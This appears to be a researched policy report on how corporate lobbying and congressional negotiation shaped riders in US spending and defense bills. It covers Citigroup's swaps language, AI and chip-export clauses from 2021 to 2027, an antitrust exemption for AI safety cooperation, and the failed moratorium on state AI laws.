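The best-documented case of a company's text getting into a spending bill involves swaps, which are contracts in which two parties exchange streams of payments. In a credit default swap, one side pays a regular fee, and the other pays out if a borrower defaults. Companies use swaps to protect themselves against risk, and banks can also use them to gamble.

Section 716 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, was meant to keep riskier swaps away from government support. Banks had to move certain swaps into separate companies that had no federal deposit insurance, or lose access to federal help. They could keep ordinary swaps on interest rates and foreign currencies.

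Citigroup's lobbyists drafted a bill to undo most of this. NHPR reports that 70 of the 85 lines in the House bill of 2013 reflected the bank's recommendations, and that legislators had copied two paragraphs word for word except for making two words plural. The public learned this only because reporters from the *New York Times* and *Mother Jones* obtained the draft, since lobbyists don't have to disclose the text they give to legislators. Representative Daniel Kildee voted for the bill in committee without knowing who wrote it, then voted against it on the floor.

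The dates come from a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Elijah Cummings by Carl Howard, a lawyer at Citigroup. Howard (2015) also defends the change at length. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill in May 2013 by 53 votes to 6, and the full House passed it in October by 292 to 122. Mother Jones' *House Passes Bill Written by Citigroup Lobbyists* (2013) notes that three Democrats on the committee switched to voting no after the press coverage. The bill had little chance in the Senate, and the Obama administration opposed it.

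In June 2014 the House Appropriations Committee added the text to a regular spending bill by voice vote, and the House passed that bill in July. In December negotiators put the same words into the year-end omnibus as section 630.

The clause then attracted far more attention than most. Warren and other Democrats campaigned against it for a week, and the head of JPMorgan Chase called legislators to support it. According to Treasury & Risk's *Big Banks Are Back* (2014), the White House chief of staff told Democrats that the administration had learned of the provision late, and urged the Senate to remove it. Meanwhile, President Obama asked members to vote for the whole package because the government would otherwise shut down. The House narrowly passed the package, and Obama signed it on December 16.

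Critics were only partly fair when they accused Congress of sneaking the clause into the bill, because its text had been public for more than a year and the House had already passed it twice. Publicity lost the clause some votes in 2013 but couldn't get it removed in 2014, when voting against it meant voting against funding the government.

American Banker's *Why Citi May Soon Regret Its Big Victory on Capitol Hill* describes the political damage to the banks, which had reminded voters of their part in the financial crisis to win a change that many analysts thought would help them only a little. The banks could already trade these swaps through affiliates. Daniel Warren, a law student at the time, sets out the arguments over the rule in *Congress's Rollback of the Dodd-Frank Swaps Push-Out Rule* (2015). Its defenders thought that taxpayers shouldn't back risky trading, while its critics thought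 that it pushed risk into companies that regulators watched less closely.

### Do contributions follow agreement?

Donors prefer politicians who already agree with them, so the senators a group funds will do more of what it wants than other senators do, even if the money changes nothing.

Much of the popular evidence doesn't address this objection. MapLight's *Wall Street Banks Contribute More Than Twice as Much to Members* (2014) compares bank contributions to members who voted for and against the December omnibus. But members were voting on 1,600 pages and the funding of the whole government, so their votes are weak evidence of their views on swaps. Votes may also attract contributions, rather than the other way around. In 2013 House aides said Democrats supported Citigroup's bill because Republicans could pass it alone, so vulnerable Democrats might as well vote for it and collect the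 industry's donations.

McKay has better evidence against the objection. Her article *What do campaign contributions buy* found that health care lobbyists favoured legislators whose committees were writing the health law, and were more likely to give to them during that work than at other times. A senator's general sympathies don't change much in a few months, so agreement alone doesn't explain the timing. But the lobbyists may simply have been paying for meetings, and the timing doesn't show that the meetings changed anything.

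Her finding about weak preferences is harder to dismiss. If groups only gave to senators who already agreed with them, the link should be strongest where senators held firm views, and she found the opposite. Some doubt remains because a group good at raising money is probably also good at drafting amendments, and a senator with no strong view may just accept the best-prepared request.

Lobbyists can also have influence when legislators already agree with them. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mostly help legislators who share their aims, by doing work that overstretched staff have no time for. Lee Drutman, a former congressional staff member, similarly told NHPR that lobbyists offer draft text, talking points and help in finding cosponsors. In the swaps case, Representative Barney Frank, one of the two legislators for whom Dodd-Frank is named, said in 2012 that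 section 716 added no protection. Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke also had doubts about it. Citigroup's lawyers wrote most of the words without needing to persuade either man.

On this evidence, lobbying seems to have more effect on which acceptable requests get a legislator's time than on the views of legislators who have made up their minds.

### Studying lobbying on AI clauses

These methods would be hard to apply to AI. Kang had to assume that a company that listed a bill had lobbied on every energy proposal in it. Under the same assumption, almost every large contractor would count as an AI lobbyist on an annual defense bill of more than a thousand pages. News reports can fill some gaps, as they did when Nvidia opposed the chip clause in the 2026 bill, but they cover only the most prominent disputes. The 2026 defense act also contains only about two dozen AI provisions, whereas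 Kang needed 538 proposals to detect an effect of 0.05 percentage points.

McKay's method would probably work better, because it needs only written requests and dated drafts. AI companies and advocacy groups publish letters and proposed wording, and researchers could compare these with successive versions of a bill. They would still miss whatever lobbyists handed over in private, just as they would have missed the Citigroup draft if nobody had leaked it.

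## What happened to AI clauses in the annual US defense bills?

Since 2020 the annual defense bills have carried most of the AI rules Congress has enacted. Clauses that assign work to a federal agency have usually survived. Negotiators have been less predictable about rules for private companies. In 2025 they dropped a clause on chip sales and kept one on investment in China. In early December 2026 they were close to accepting three chip measures, one of them much stricter than the chip clause they dropped in 2025.

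The explanatory statements seldom give reasons for such choices. A typical entry on a dropped clause says only that one chamber's bill contained it, the other's had nothing similar, and the agreement leaves it out, so quiet opposition may never become public.

### Research programs and a report on catastrophes

The defense act for fiscal year 2021 included an entire law on civilian AI research, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The leading Democrat and Republican on the House science committee had introduced it as a separate bill in March 2020, and the House added it to its defense bill that summer. The act created a White House office to coordinate federal AI research and required NIST, the federal standards agency, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It also set up a task force to plan a national AI research resource, a shared pool of computing power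 and data for academic researchers. President Trump vetoed the defense act over disputes unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021.

Two years later the defense act included the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, sponsored by Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters, the leaders of the Senate's homeland security committee. It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, a year to assess the risk of events that could set back human civilization worldwide, and it requires a new assessment every ten years. The bill as introduced would have given this work to a committee of officials from across the government. The act names pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies, and it defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. It also requires the department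 to add a plan for feeding, sheltering and protecting civilians after a catastrophe to the government's emergency plans, and to test that plan in an exercise.

The research organization RAND published the assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline, and included AI as one of six hazards. RAND judged that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. The clause added AI catastrophe to a federal agency's duties but required nothing of AI companies.

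The fiscal 2025 act required the National Security Agency (NSA) to maintain an AI Security Center, which the agency had already opened on its own in 2023. The center writes guidance on preventing attacks on AI systems and encourages their secure use in defense. The act also made it national policy that AI must not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

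Congress left out the CREATE AI Act, which would have made the national AI research resource permanent, although the measure had sponsors from both parties in both chambers. A task force created in 2021 through the defense bill had planned the resource and estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over its first six years. The cost and the lack of a defense purpose are both plausible explanations for the omission. The act had no prominent opponent comparable to Nvidia in the later fights over chips.

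### What the 2026 act kept

ETO, a Georgetown University group that runs the AGORA database of AI laws, counts 37 AI-related sections in the fiscal 2026 act. Other trackers count nearly two dozen, depending on how much a section must concern AI to qualify. Most of the sections require the Pentagon to use AI faster, use it more carefully or study it. *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, contrasts this mixture with the president's AI Action Plan, which it describes as nearly all acceleration.

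Section 1533 sets up a team from across the Pentagon to assess the AI models the department uses. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, says the team must develop a standard assessment framework for existing models and department-wide guidelines for buying new ones. A company that wants to sell a model to the Pentagon may therefore have to meet the standard, but the section places no duty on other companies.

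Section 1535 creates the AI Futures Steering Committee, led jointly by the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and its second-ranking military officer, to write policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist. The committee must forecast how current research could lead to artificial general intelligence, compare the progress of rivals such as China, and draft a strategy for adopting and overseeing such systems. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and the committee ends at the end of that year. The negotiators removed the definition of artificial general intelligence but kept the duty to plan for it.

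Section 6601 directs the NSA, through the center that Congress had written into law a year earlier, to produce guidance on protecting advanced AI systems from theft and sabotage by foreign states. The section was part of the annual intelligence bill, which Congress now routinely folds into the defense act. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, gets the model's abilities without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. Companies don't have to follow the guidance, although the government might later write parts of it into contracts.

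Section 1513 goes further by requiring the Pentagon to write physical and cyber security requirements for the AI it buys and put them into its contracts. The clause survived even though contractors will have to pay to comply. A contractor can charge the Pentagon more to cover some of the cost, or decline the contract if the terms are too burdensome, so it has less reason to fight the requirements than a company facing a rule for the whole market.

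### A "noncontroversial" clause with powerful opponents

The GAIN AI Act would have applied to the whole market. It would have required manufacturers to fill outstanding American orders before selling advanced chips to buyers in China and other countries of concern, and barred them from offering foreign buyers better terms. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had introduced it as a separate bill.

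The clause had a strong sponsor in Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. On September 4, 2025, he proposed an amendment that included it, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). The clause then went into the manager's package, which Washington Technology describes as a set of noncontroversial amendments, and the Senate passed the whole bill on October 9.

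The clause was already controversial outside the Senate. By late September, David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, was urging senators to remove it, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association asked the leaders of both chambers to remove it while the bill was on the Senate floor (Punchbowl News' *Chip industry fights 'America First' export control proposal*). Nvidia argued that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, so the bill would restrict competition to fix a problem that didn't exist. Supporters answered that chips were scarce and that young American companies and universities shouldn't have to wait behind Chinese buyers.

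A manager's package is noncontroversial only in the sense that no senator objected strongly enough to keep an item out. Opponents in industry or the White House may prefer to wait for later negotiations. Stopping the clause in the Senate would have required a senator to block it publicly, against the Armed Services chairman, while the later negotiations were private. Nvidia and Sacks therefore had a reason to wait, but nobody has shown that they planned it that way.

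The clause was missing from the House bill, which helped its opponents. The House had never voted for it, so House negotiators gave up nothing by rejecting it. If both chambers had passed it, opponents would have needed to persuade both sets of negotiators. Export controls also fall under the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, whose consent the Armed Services leaders would normally want.

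In early December, Nextgov/FCW reported, citing two sources, that the clause would probably be cut. Roll Call (2026) later noted that negotiators removed it even though it had supporters in both parties. They also left out a federal ban on state AI laws, which the House majority leader had said did not belong in a defense bill (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025)).

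Part of the GAIN AI Act survived outside the defense bill. On December 8, two days before the House approved the final text, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to China, a reversal of longstanding policy that Lawfare traces to earlier disputes over a weaker chip. The Commerce Department issued a rule allowing the sales in January 2026. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the rule incorporated the core principles of the GAIN AI Act. For example, exporters must certify that sales to China won't leave American customers short. Banks has an interest in describing a defeat as a partial victory, but the overlap is real, and a comparison of bill texts would miss it. However, an agency can rewrite such a rule much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

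### Investment limits and the value of trying again

Limits on American investment in Chinese technology, called outbound rules because they cover money leaving the country, had a longer history of failure. The US government has reviewed foreign purchases of American companies for decades, but until recently an American fund could usually invest in a Chinese AI or chip company without telling the government.

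Senators John Cornyn and Bob Casey introduced a bill to review such deals in 2021, and the House included a version in its large competition bill of early 2022. Business groups objected, and that summer Congress left the provision out of the CHIPS and Science Act, which it passed in place of the larger package. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add a milder version, which required notifying the Treasury of such deals, to the fiscal 2024 defense bill. The House defense bill had no similar provision, and the final act left it out. Patrick McHenry, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, preferred sanctions on named Chinese companies to rules for whole sectors.

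The investment measure had its best chance so far in December 2024, because congressional leaders had put it into their year-end spending package. The package collapsed for reasons that had little to do with investment policy, and the measure failed with it. In autumn 2025 the Senate put investment limits into its fiscal 2026 defense bill, and the House version again had no equivalent. This time the limits became law, under the same name as the measure in the abandoned package.

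The measure passed in 2025 even though the House again had no matching clause, a gap that had hurt it in 2023, and investors still faced costs. McHenry had left Congress that January, and the enacted text gave both sides of the earlier dispute something by combining sanctions on particular Chinese companies with rules for sectors such as AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. The Treasury had also begun enforcing its own investment rules that month, under an order by President Biden. Investors were therefore already paying lawyers to check their deals, so a statute added less to their costs than it would have in 2022.

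The departure of an opponent, the compromise over sanctions and the Treasury rule all contributed, so persistence alone is a poor explanation. The repeated attempts still mattered, because by 2025 the sponsors had text that leaders of both parties had already accepted once and didn't have to start a new negotiation in the last weeks of the year.

### The chip bills of 2026

Supporters of chip controls prepared more for their next attempt, the AI Overwatch Act, sponsored by Representative Brian Mast. It would give Congress a say over sales of advanced AI chips to China and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which Mast chairs, approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia's China win* (2026)). Sacks was still opposed. Roll Call quotes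 Mast's reply to him: "You can advise him to sell H200 chips to China if you want".

In June a coalition organized by FDD Action, a national security advocacy group, asked Congress to put five AI export measures into the defense bill. In its letter, FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), the coalition argued that China was closing the gap through smuggling, remote access to chips in foreign data centers, and distillation (training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one).

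The House passed its fiscal 2027 defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines (Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That bill does not appear to have contained the chip measures, which entered through the Senate. The Senate manager's amendment was due to include three of them, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press report that Banks's office republished. The three were the AI Overwatch Act; the MATCH Act, which would push allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China; and the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track their AI chips abroad to catch smugglers.

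The Senate text shortened the AI Overwatch Act's ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months. Banks also presented the bill as writing the existing controls in the administration's H200 rule into law. Both changes gave the White House less to object to, but the tech industry still opposed all three measures.

China's government objected publicly within days (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In September Mills reported that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or weaken the measures, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren was attacking Nvidia's influence (*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). In November Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued that the measures would harm the American chip industry and called for a bill without them (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

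Senate Democrats voted in July against starting debate on the defense bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke 2026) compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's text, so the full Senate had apparently still not passed a version. The GAIN AI Act had passed the Senate as part of an earlier defense bill but did not become law. Its successors advanced through private negotiation without a vote by the full Senate.

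The last consent needed came from Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which has authority over export controls. On December 3, 2026, he backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). That morning his committee had questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told Scott he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. Scott said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

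*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and that Scott's approval was the last they needed. As of December 5, the negotiated text was expected within days. Both chambers must still pass it, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. The December 2024 package also had the necessary approvals but collapsed within about a day. A defense bill has no government shutdown deadline, so leaders have time to repair a failed agreement, but a dispute can also drag on.

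The scandal around Nvidia may have helped. Huang had just spent more than 11 hours answering House investigators about the company's dealings and his relationship with a woman whom intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to China. That made it awkward to side with Nvidia in public. But the House committee's vote and the Senate amendment came months before the hearings, so the scandal can't explain that earlier support.

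### Permission to cooperate on safety

Another 2026 clause would give AI companies a narrow exemption from antitrust law and would regulate nobody. Competing companies risk breaking antitrust law if they agree to hold back a product, because that can keep prices high. AI developers therefore face legal uncertainty if they want to delay a dangerous model together, even for safety reasons. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured the exemption in the bill earlier in the year.

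In June Representative Bob Latta drafted an amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33, the House's text for the defense bill, that would protect companies that share information about AI risks. Banks and the California Democrat Adam Schiff introduced a similar measure in the Senate on July 23 as a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill appears to be the proposal Gold describes.

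Suppose two developers find that their next models could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and agree to hold both back for three months. Under the Banks–Schiff bill, they would first send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice stating the specific risk and the scope of the delay. They would not need approval or a reply. If sued, they would have to prove, on the balance of the evidence, that they acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed security risk. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the agreement, but would have to show that it was likely to increase such risks overall, for example because a less careful rival would take the lead.

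The listed risks cover theft by hostile countries, help with chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons, and disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor it or shut it down, and AI that improves itself in ways that create any of those dangers. A company could therefore use the exemption to delay training as well as release.

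The sponsors' announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), describes an explicit ban on price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts, but in the bill that ban limits only the permission to share information. Agreements to delay or limit a model must instead pass a test of exclusive purpose, under which other motives can play only an insubstantial part. A court might reach the same result under that test, but a company's lawyers could not point to an explicit ban.

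The announcement puts Chinese espionage in its title and mentions loss of control over AI further down. Its supporters include Google, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. That coalition is wider than any of the chip bills had, but support outside Congress does not guarantee the consent of the House and Senate Judiciary committees, which handle antitrust law and which neither Banks nor Latta leads. Press coverage of the December agreement has focused on the chip measures, and only the published text will show whether the antitrust exemption survived.

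### Opposition, a single chamber, or cost?

The table covers the main AI clauses from these bills and three minor ones that the negotiators dropped in 2025. "None known" means no organised opponent is on the public record.

| Clause and fiscal year | Where it started | Who must act | Known objector | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative, 2021 | House | Federal science agencies | None known | Enacted |
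| Global catastrophic risk assessment, 2023 | Senate | Homeland Security and FEMA | None known | Enacted, without the proposed committee |
| AI Security Center, 2025 | Senate | NSA | None known | Enacted |
| National AI research resource, 2025 | Separate bills in both chambers | National Science Foundation | None known | Left out |
| Model assessment (section 1533), 2026 | Senate | Pentagon | None known | Enacted |
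| AI Futures Steering Committee (section 1535), 2026 | Both chambers | Pentagon | None known | Enacted, without a definition of artificial general intelligence |
| Protecting AI from theft (section 6601), 2026 | Annual intelligence bill | NSA | None known | Enacted |
| Limits on investment in China, 2026 | Senate | Investors and the Treasury | House Financial Services chairman, in 2023 | Enacted after three failures |
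| GAIN AI Act, 2026 | Senate | Chip makers | Nvidia, the chip industry's association, the White House AI adviser | Dropped |
| Up to twelve generative AI tools, 2026 | House | Pentagon | None known | Dropped |
| AI platform for missile warning, 2026 | Senate | Pentagon | None known | Dropped |
| Digital content provenance, 2026 | Senate | Pentagon | None known | Dropped |
| AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts, 2027 | Senate | Chip makers, equipment makers and the Commerce Department | Nvidia, AMD and other tech companies | Leaders agreed to include them; no final text yet |
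| Antitrust exemption, 2027 | Senate, with a similar House amendment | AI companies that choose to use it | None known | Undecided |

These rows can't be used to calculate a survival rate. They include the dropped clauses because someone noticed the loss, and they omit dozens of modest sections that passed without comment.

Corporate opposition explains the omission of the GAIN AI Act better than it explains the others. The requirement for up to twelve AI tools, for instance, had no visible opponents. It may have become unnecessary, since the Pentagon launched its own generative AI platform on December 9, 2025, the day before the House voted on the final text. Nvidia also opposed the 2026 chip bills but has not stopped them so far. In 2025 the company had an ally who could speak for the White House, while in 2026 its opponents included the chairmen of the committees responsible for exports.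 A company's objection seems to matter most when someone with a say in the final text shares it.

Starting in only one chamber is a handicap, and every clause dropped from the 2026 drafts had started that way. But so had the model assessment section and the investment limits, and both became law. The investment limits are the better test because the same proposal had one-chamber support twice, and it failed in 2023 but became law in 2025. A clause that only one chamber has passed needs someone in the other chamber to want it, or at least not to mind it. Matching text in both bills is useful partly because it shows that such people exist.

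Cost to private companies does not determine whether a clause survives either. Investors pay for the outbound investment limits, and contractors pay for the security requirements in section 1513. If the chip bills become law, Nvidia will lose access to part of the Chinese market for its best products for at least a year and a half. Yet negotiators have dropped several clauses that would have cost companies nothing. Costs create opponents and make a clause harder to pass, but both the investment limits and the chip bills had organised supporters who worked on them for years, and a national security purpose that members of both parties wanted to claim.

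None of these clauses would require a company to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities or report an accident, so their history offers little evidence of how such a requirement would fare. The chip and investment rules are the nearest comparison, but they attract support because they restrict dealings with China, an advantage a domestic safety rule would not have.

The published text of the 2027 act will help to distinguish between the explanations. The antitrust exemption costs companies nothing and has Google's support, while the sponsors of the chip bills have had a long fight with the industry. If the chip bills become law and the exemption is dropped, neither cost nor corporate opposition can explain the difference, and the leaders of the Judiciary committees will be the first people to ask about it.

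## Why did the ban on state AI laws fail twice as a rider?

The House passed a ban on state AI laws in May 2025 as part of a tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Negotiators later kept the ban out of the 2026 defense act as well. When Congress displaces state laws, which is called preemption, it normally sets a national standard in their place, as it did for food labels in 1990. The 2025 ban set no standard, and *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an investigation of the lobbying by the newsletter Obsolete, found no real precedent for that.

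### Eleven days in the House

The idea came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who in May 2024 proposed a "learning period" in which states would hold off on regulating AI. He modeled it on the 1998 law that temporarily barred some internet taxes. A year later Senator Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked a panel of technology executives whether they would support a ten-year learning period. Hendrix (2025) reports in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* that OpenAI's Sam Altman wasn't sure what the phrase meant but liked the sound of a single, light federal approach.

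A few days after that hearing, on Sunday, May 11, Representative Brett Guthrie published the House Energy and Commerce Committee's share of the Republican budget reconciliation bill. The ban was a subsection of a section about modernizing the federal government's computer systems. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The placement seems meant to hide the ban, but it probably had a procedural purpose too. Reconciliation bills must deal with the budget, and one analyst thought the committee was preparing to argue that conflicting state laws would hinder federal purchases of AI.

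Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) reports that Guthrie said the wording came from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and members of the House's AI task force. In February, Obernolte had told a technology conference that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

Opponents on the committee found the ban within two days of publication, when the Florida Democrat Kathy Castor read out letters of protest from Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups at a committee meeting. An amendment to delete the ban failed by 24 votes to 29, and a second attempt failed in the House Rules Committee. The committee made one concession after consulting consumer groups, exempting state laws that carry criminal penalties, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* from IAPP,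 an association of privacy professionals.

Taxes and spending still took most of the attention. House leaders finished the 1,037-page bill at 10:40 p.m. on May 21, and the House passed it the next morning by 215 votes to 214. On June 3 Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted yes, wrote that she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no if she had. The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025) reports that another Republican, Mike Flood, also had regrets, but he had missed a different clause, on judges' power to punish contempt of court. Greene seems to be the only member who said this about the AI ban.

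The bill passed by one vote, so a no from Greene would have sunk it if nothing else had changed. House leaders would probably have bargained with her first, so the ban's obscurity mainly spared its sponsors a negotiation. The ban also escaped the notice of only part of the House, since at least one Democrat had raised it during the floor debate.

### A ban turned into a grant condition

In the Senate, the ban had to comply with the Byrd rule, a risk that Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) had noted in May. Republicans held 53 seats, so if an objection under the rule succeeded, they would need votes from seven Democrats to keep the ban.

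Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal funding. His text gave the National Telecommunications and Information Administration $500 million to help states deploy AI, which the agency would distribute through BEAD, its existing $42.45 billion program for extending broadband to places without it. A state that accepted any of the new money would have to stop enforcing its restrictions on AI for ten years. States could decline the money and keep enforcing their restrictions, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fact sheet, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, stresses that the pause was voluntary.

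To the surprise of lobbyists on both sides, the Senate parliamentarian accepted this on the weekend of June 21. But Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, concluded that the bill's plain wording put all $42.45 billion at risk, not just the new money. They also thought the wording would let AI companies sue to stop a state from enforcing its laws. A grant condition binds the government that gives the money and the state that takes it, so it was hard to describe a right for outsiders to sue as a grant condition.

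The parliamentarian reopened her review and on June 27 allowed the clause, provided its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Senate Democrats and Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Obsolete interpreted the revised text as still putting a state's older broadband money at risk if the state took any of the new money.

The redraft satisfied the parliamentarian but weakened the case for the ban. An even split of the $500 million would give each state $10 million. California could easily refuse that and keep all its AI laws, the ones the industry most wanted to stop. Montana and New York were due similar sums from the broadband program, but the money equals 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent of New York's. The offer therefore put the most pressure on rural states run by Republicans, which had been less inclined to regulate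 AI. It also let opponents warn that rural internet money was in danger. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concluded that the link to broadband had backfired.

### A deal that lasted less than a day

If every Democrat voted to delete the clause, four Republican votes would be enough to remove it. On June 27 The Texas Tribune (2025) named four determined Republican opponents: Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The same day, seventeen Republican governors (2025) asked congressional leaders to strip the provision but praised the rest of the bill. Their states had elected 32 of the 53 Republican senators, including the majority leader, John Thune.

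Cruz tried to win over Blackburn, who wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act in force. The act protects artists against AI copies of their voices and likenesses. On the last weekend of June they agreed to cut the pause from ten years to five and to exempt state laws on child safety and the use of a person's name, voice or image. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

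That phrase undid the agreement. In a June 30 letter, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) argued that laws written to stop AI copies or protect children from chatbots burden AI by design, so the exemption would protect few of them. According to IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*, the letter seems to have prompted Blackburn to ask for the phrase to be removed, and when Cruz refused, she withdrew. This was risky for her, because her own online safety bills needed the goodwill of the commerce committees. *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives more credit to right-wing media, relaying a claim that Steve Bannon's talk show persuaded her.

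Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in proposing to delete the whole section. The Senate was in the middle of a "vote-a-rama", in which senators can force votes on one amendment after another before a reconciliation bill passes. The amendment passed by 99 to 1. Cruz voted for it, and the only senator against, Thom Tillis, was voting against every amendment. The margin is a poor measure of how many senators disliked the ban, because its supporters had nothing to gain by publicly defending it once it was sure to lose.

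### One national rule, or no rule

Supporters of the ban mostly objected to the cost of complying with differing state laws. In June the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and many local chambers wrote that states and cities had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year. They argued that the strictest states would in effect set the rules for the others, because companies prefer to sell one national product. They said small businesses would suffer most because they can't afford to track fifty sets of requirements. In the Chamber's survey, a quarter of small business owners said worries about legal compliance were keeping them from using AI. Supporters also argued that a pause would give Congress time to write national rules.

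Thierer added that older laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products would still apply to AI during a pause. Cruz and others also presented the ban as a way to stay ahead of China.

Opponents repeatedly objected that there was no federal rule to replace the state laws. The governors listed existing laws, such as Utah's requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and complained that the ban would suspend them in favor of "as-yet-unwritten regulations". Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but wrote in the *New York Times* that without a federal plan the country would get "the worst of both worlds".

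They also doubted the patchwork argument. When Obsolete's reporter asked for two state AI laws that no company could obey at once, a prominent supporter of the ban pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. Differing definitions make compliance more expensive but not impossible, and the Chamber's complaint about cost doesn't depend on any two laws contradicting each other.

The two sides also disagreed about how state laws affect Congress. Blackburn noted that Congress had failed for years to pass laws on privacy and children's safety online, so a pause on state AI laws could easily mean that neither the states nor Congress regulated AI. Obernolte believed the states were part of the reason for those failures, because state legislators had grown attached to their own privacy laws and helped block a federal one. He expected the same to happen with AI unless Congress acted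 first.

### The defense bill and the executive order

The sponsors tried again in November 2025, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise sought to put preemption into the fiscal 2026 defense bill. Both chambers had already passed their versions without it, and nobody published the text of the clause, according to MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*. The announcement came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed the plan.

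Supporters had gained one advantage since July. President Trump took no public position on the ban during the first fight, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025), but now he asked Congress to preempt state AI laws (Insurance Journal, *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*, 2025).

Opponents also organized quickly. More than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress, and so did a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general on November 25 (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). Hawley argued that most of the laws at stake came from Republican states trying to protect children and families.

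On December 2 Scalise gave up on adding the ban to the defense bill but promised to look for another bill to add it to. PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025) quotes him calling the defense bill "a bill that you have to build a separate coalition on". Leaders need Democratic votes to pass it in the Senate, and nearly all Democrats had opposed the ban.

Republican leaders had reportedly asked Trump to hold back an executive order on state AI laws while they tried to pass the ban in the defense bill, according to a news story reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). He signed the order on December 11. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that keep them, which revived Cruz's method without a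 vote in Congress. In November, Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, had attacked a leaked draft of the order as an attempt to override state legislatures through federal funding.

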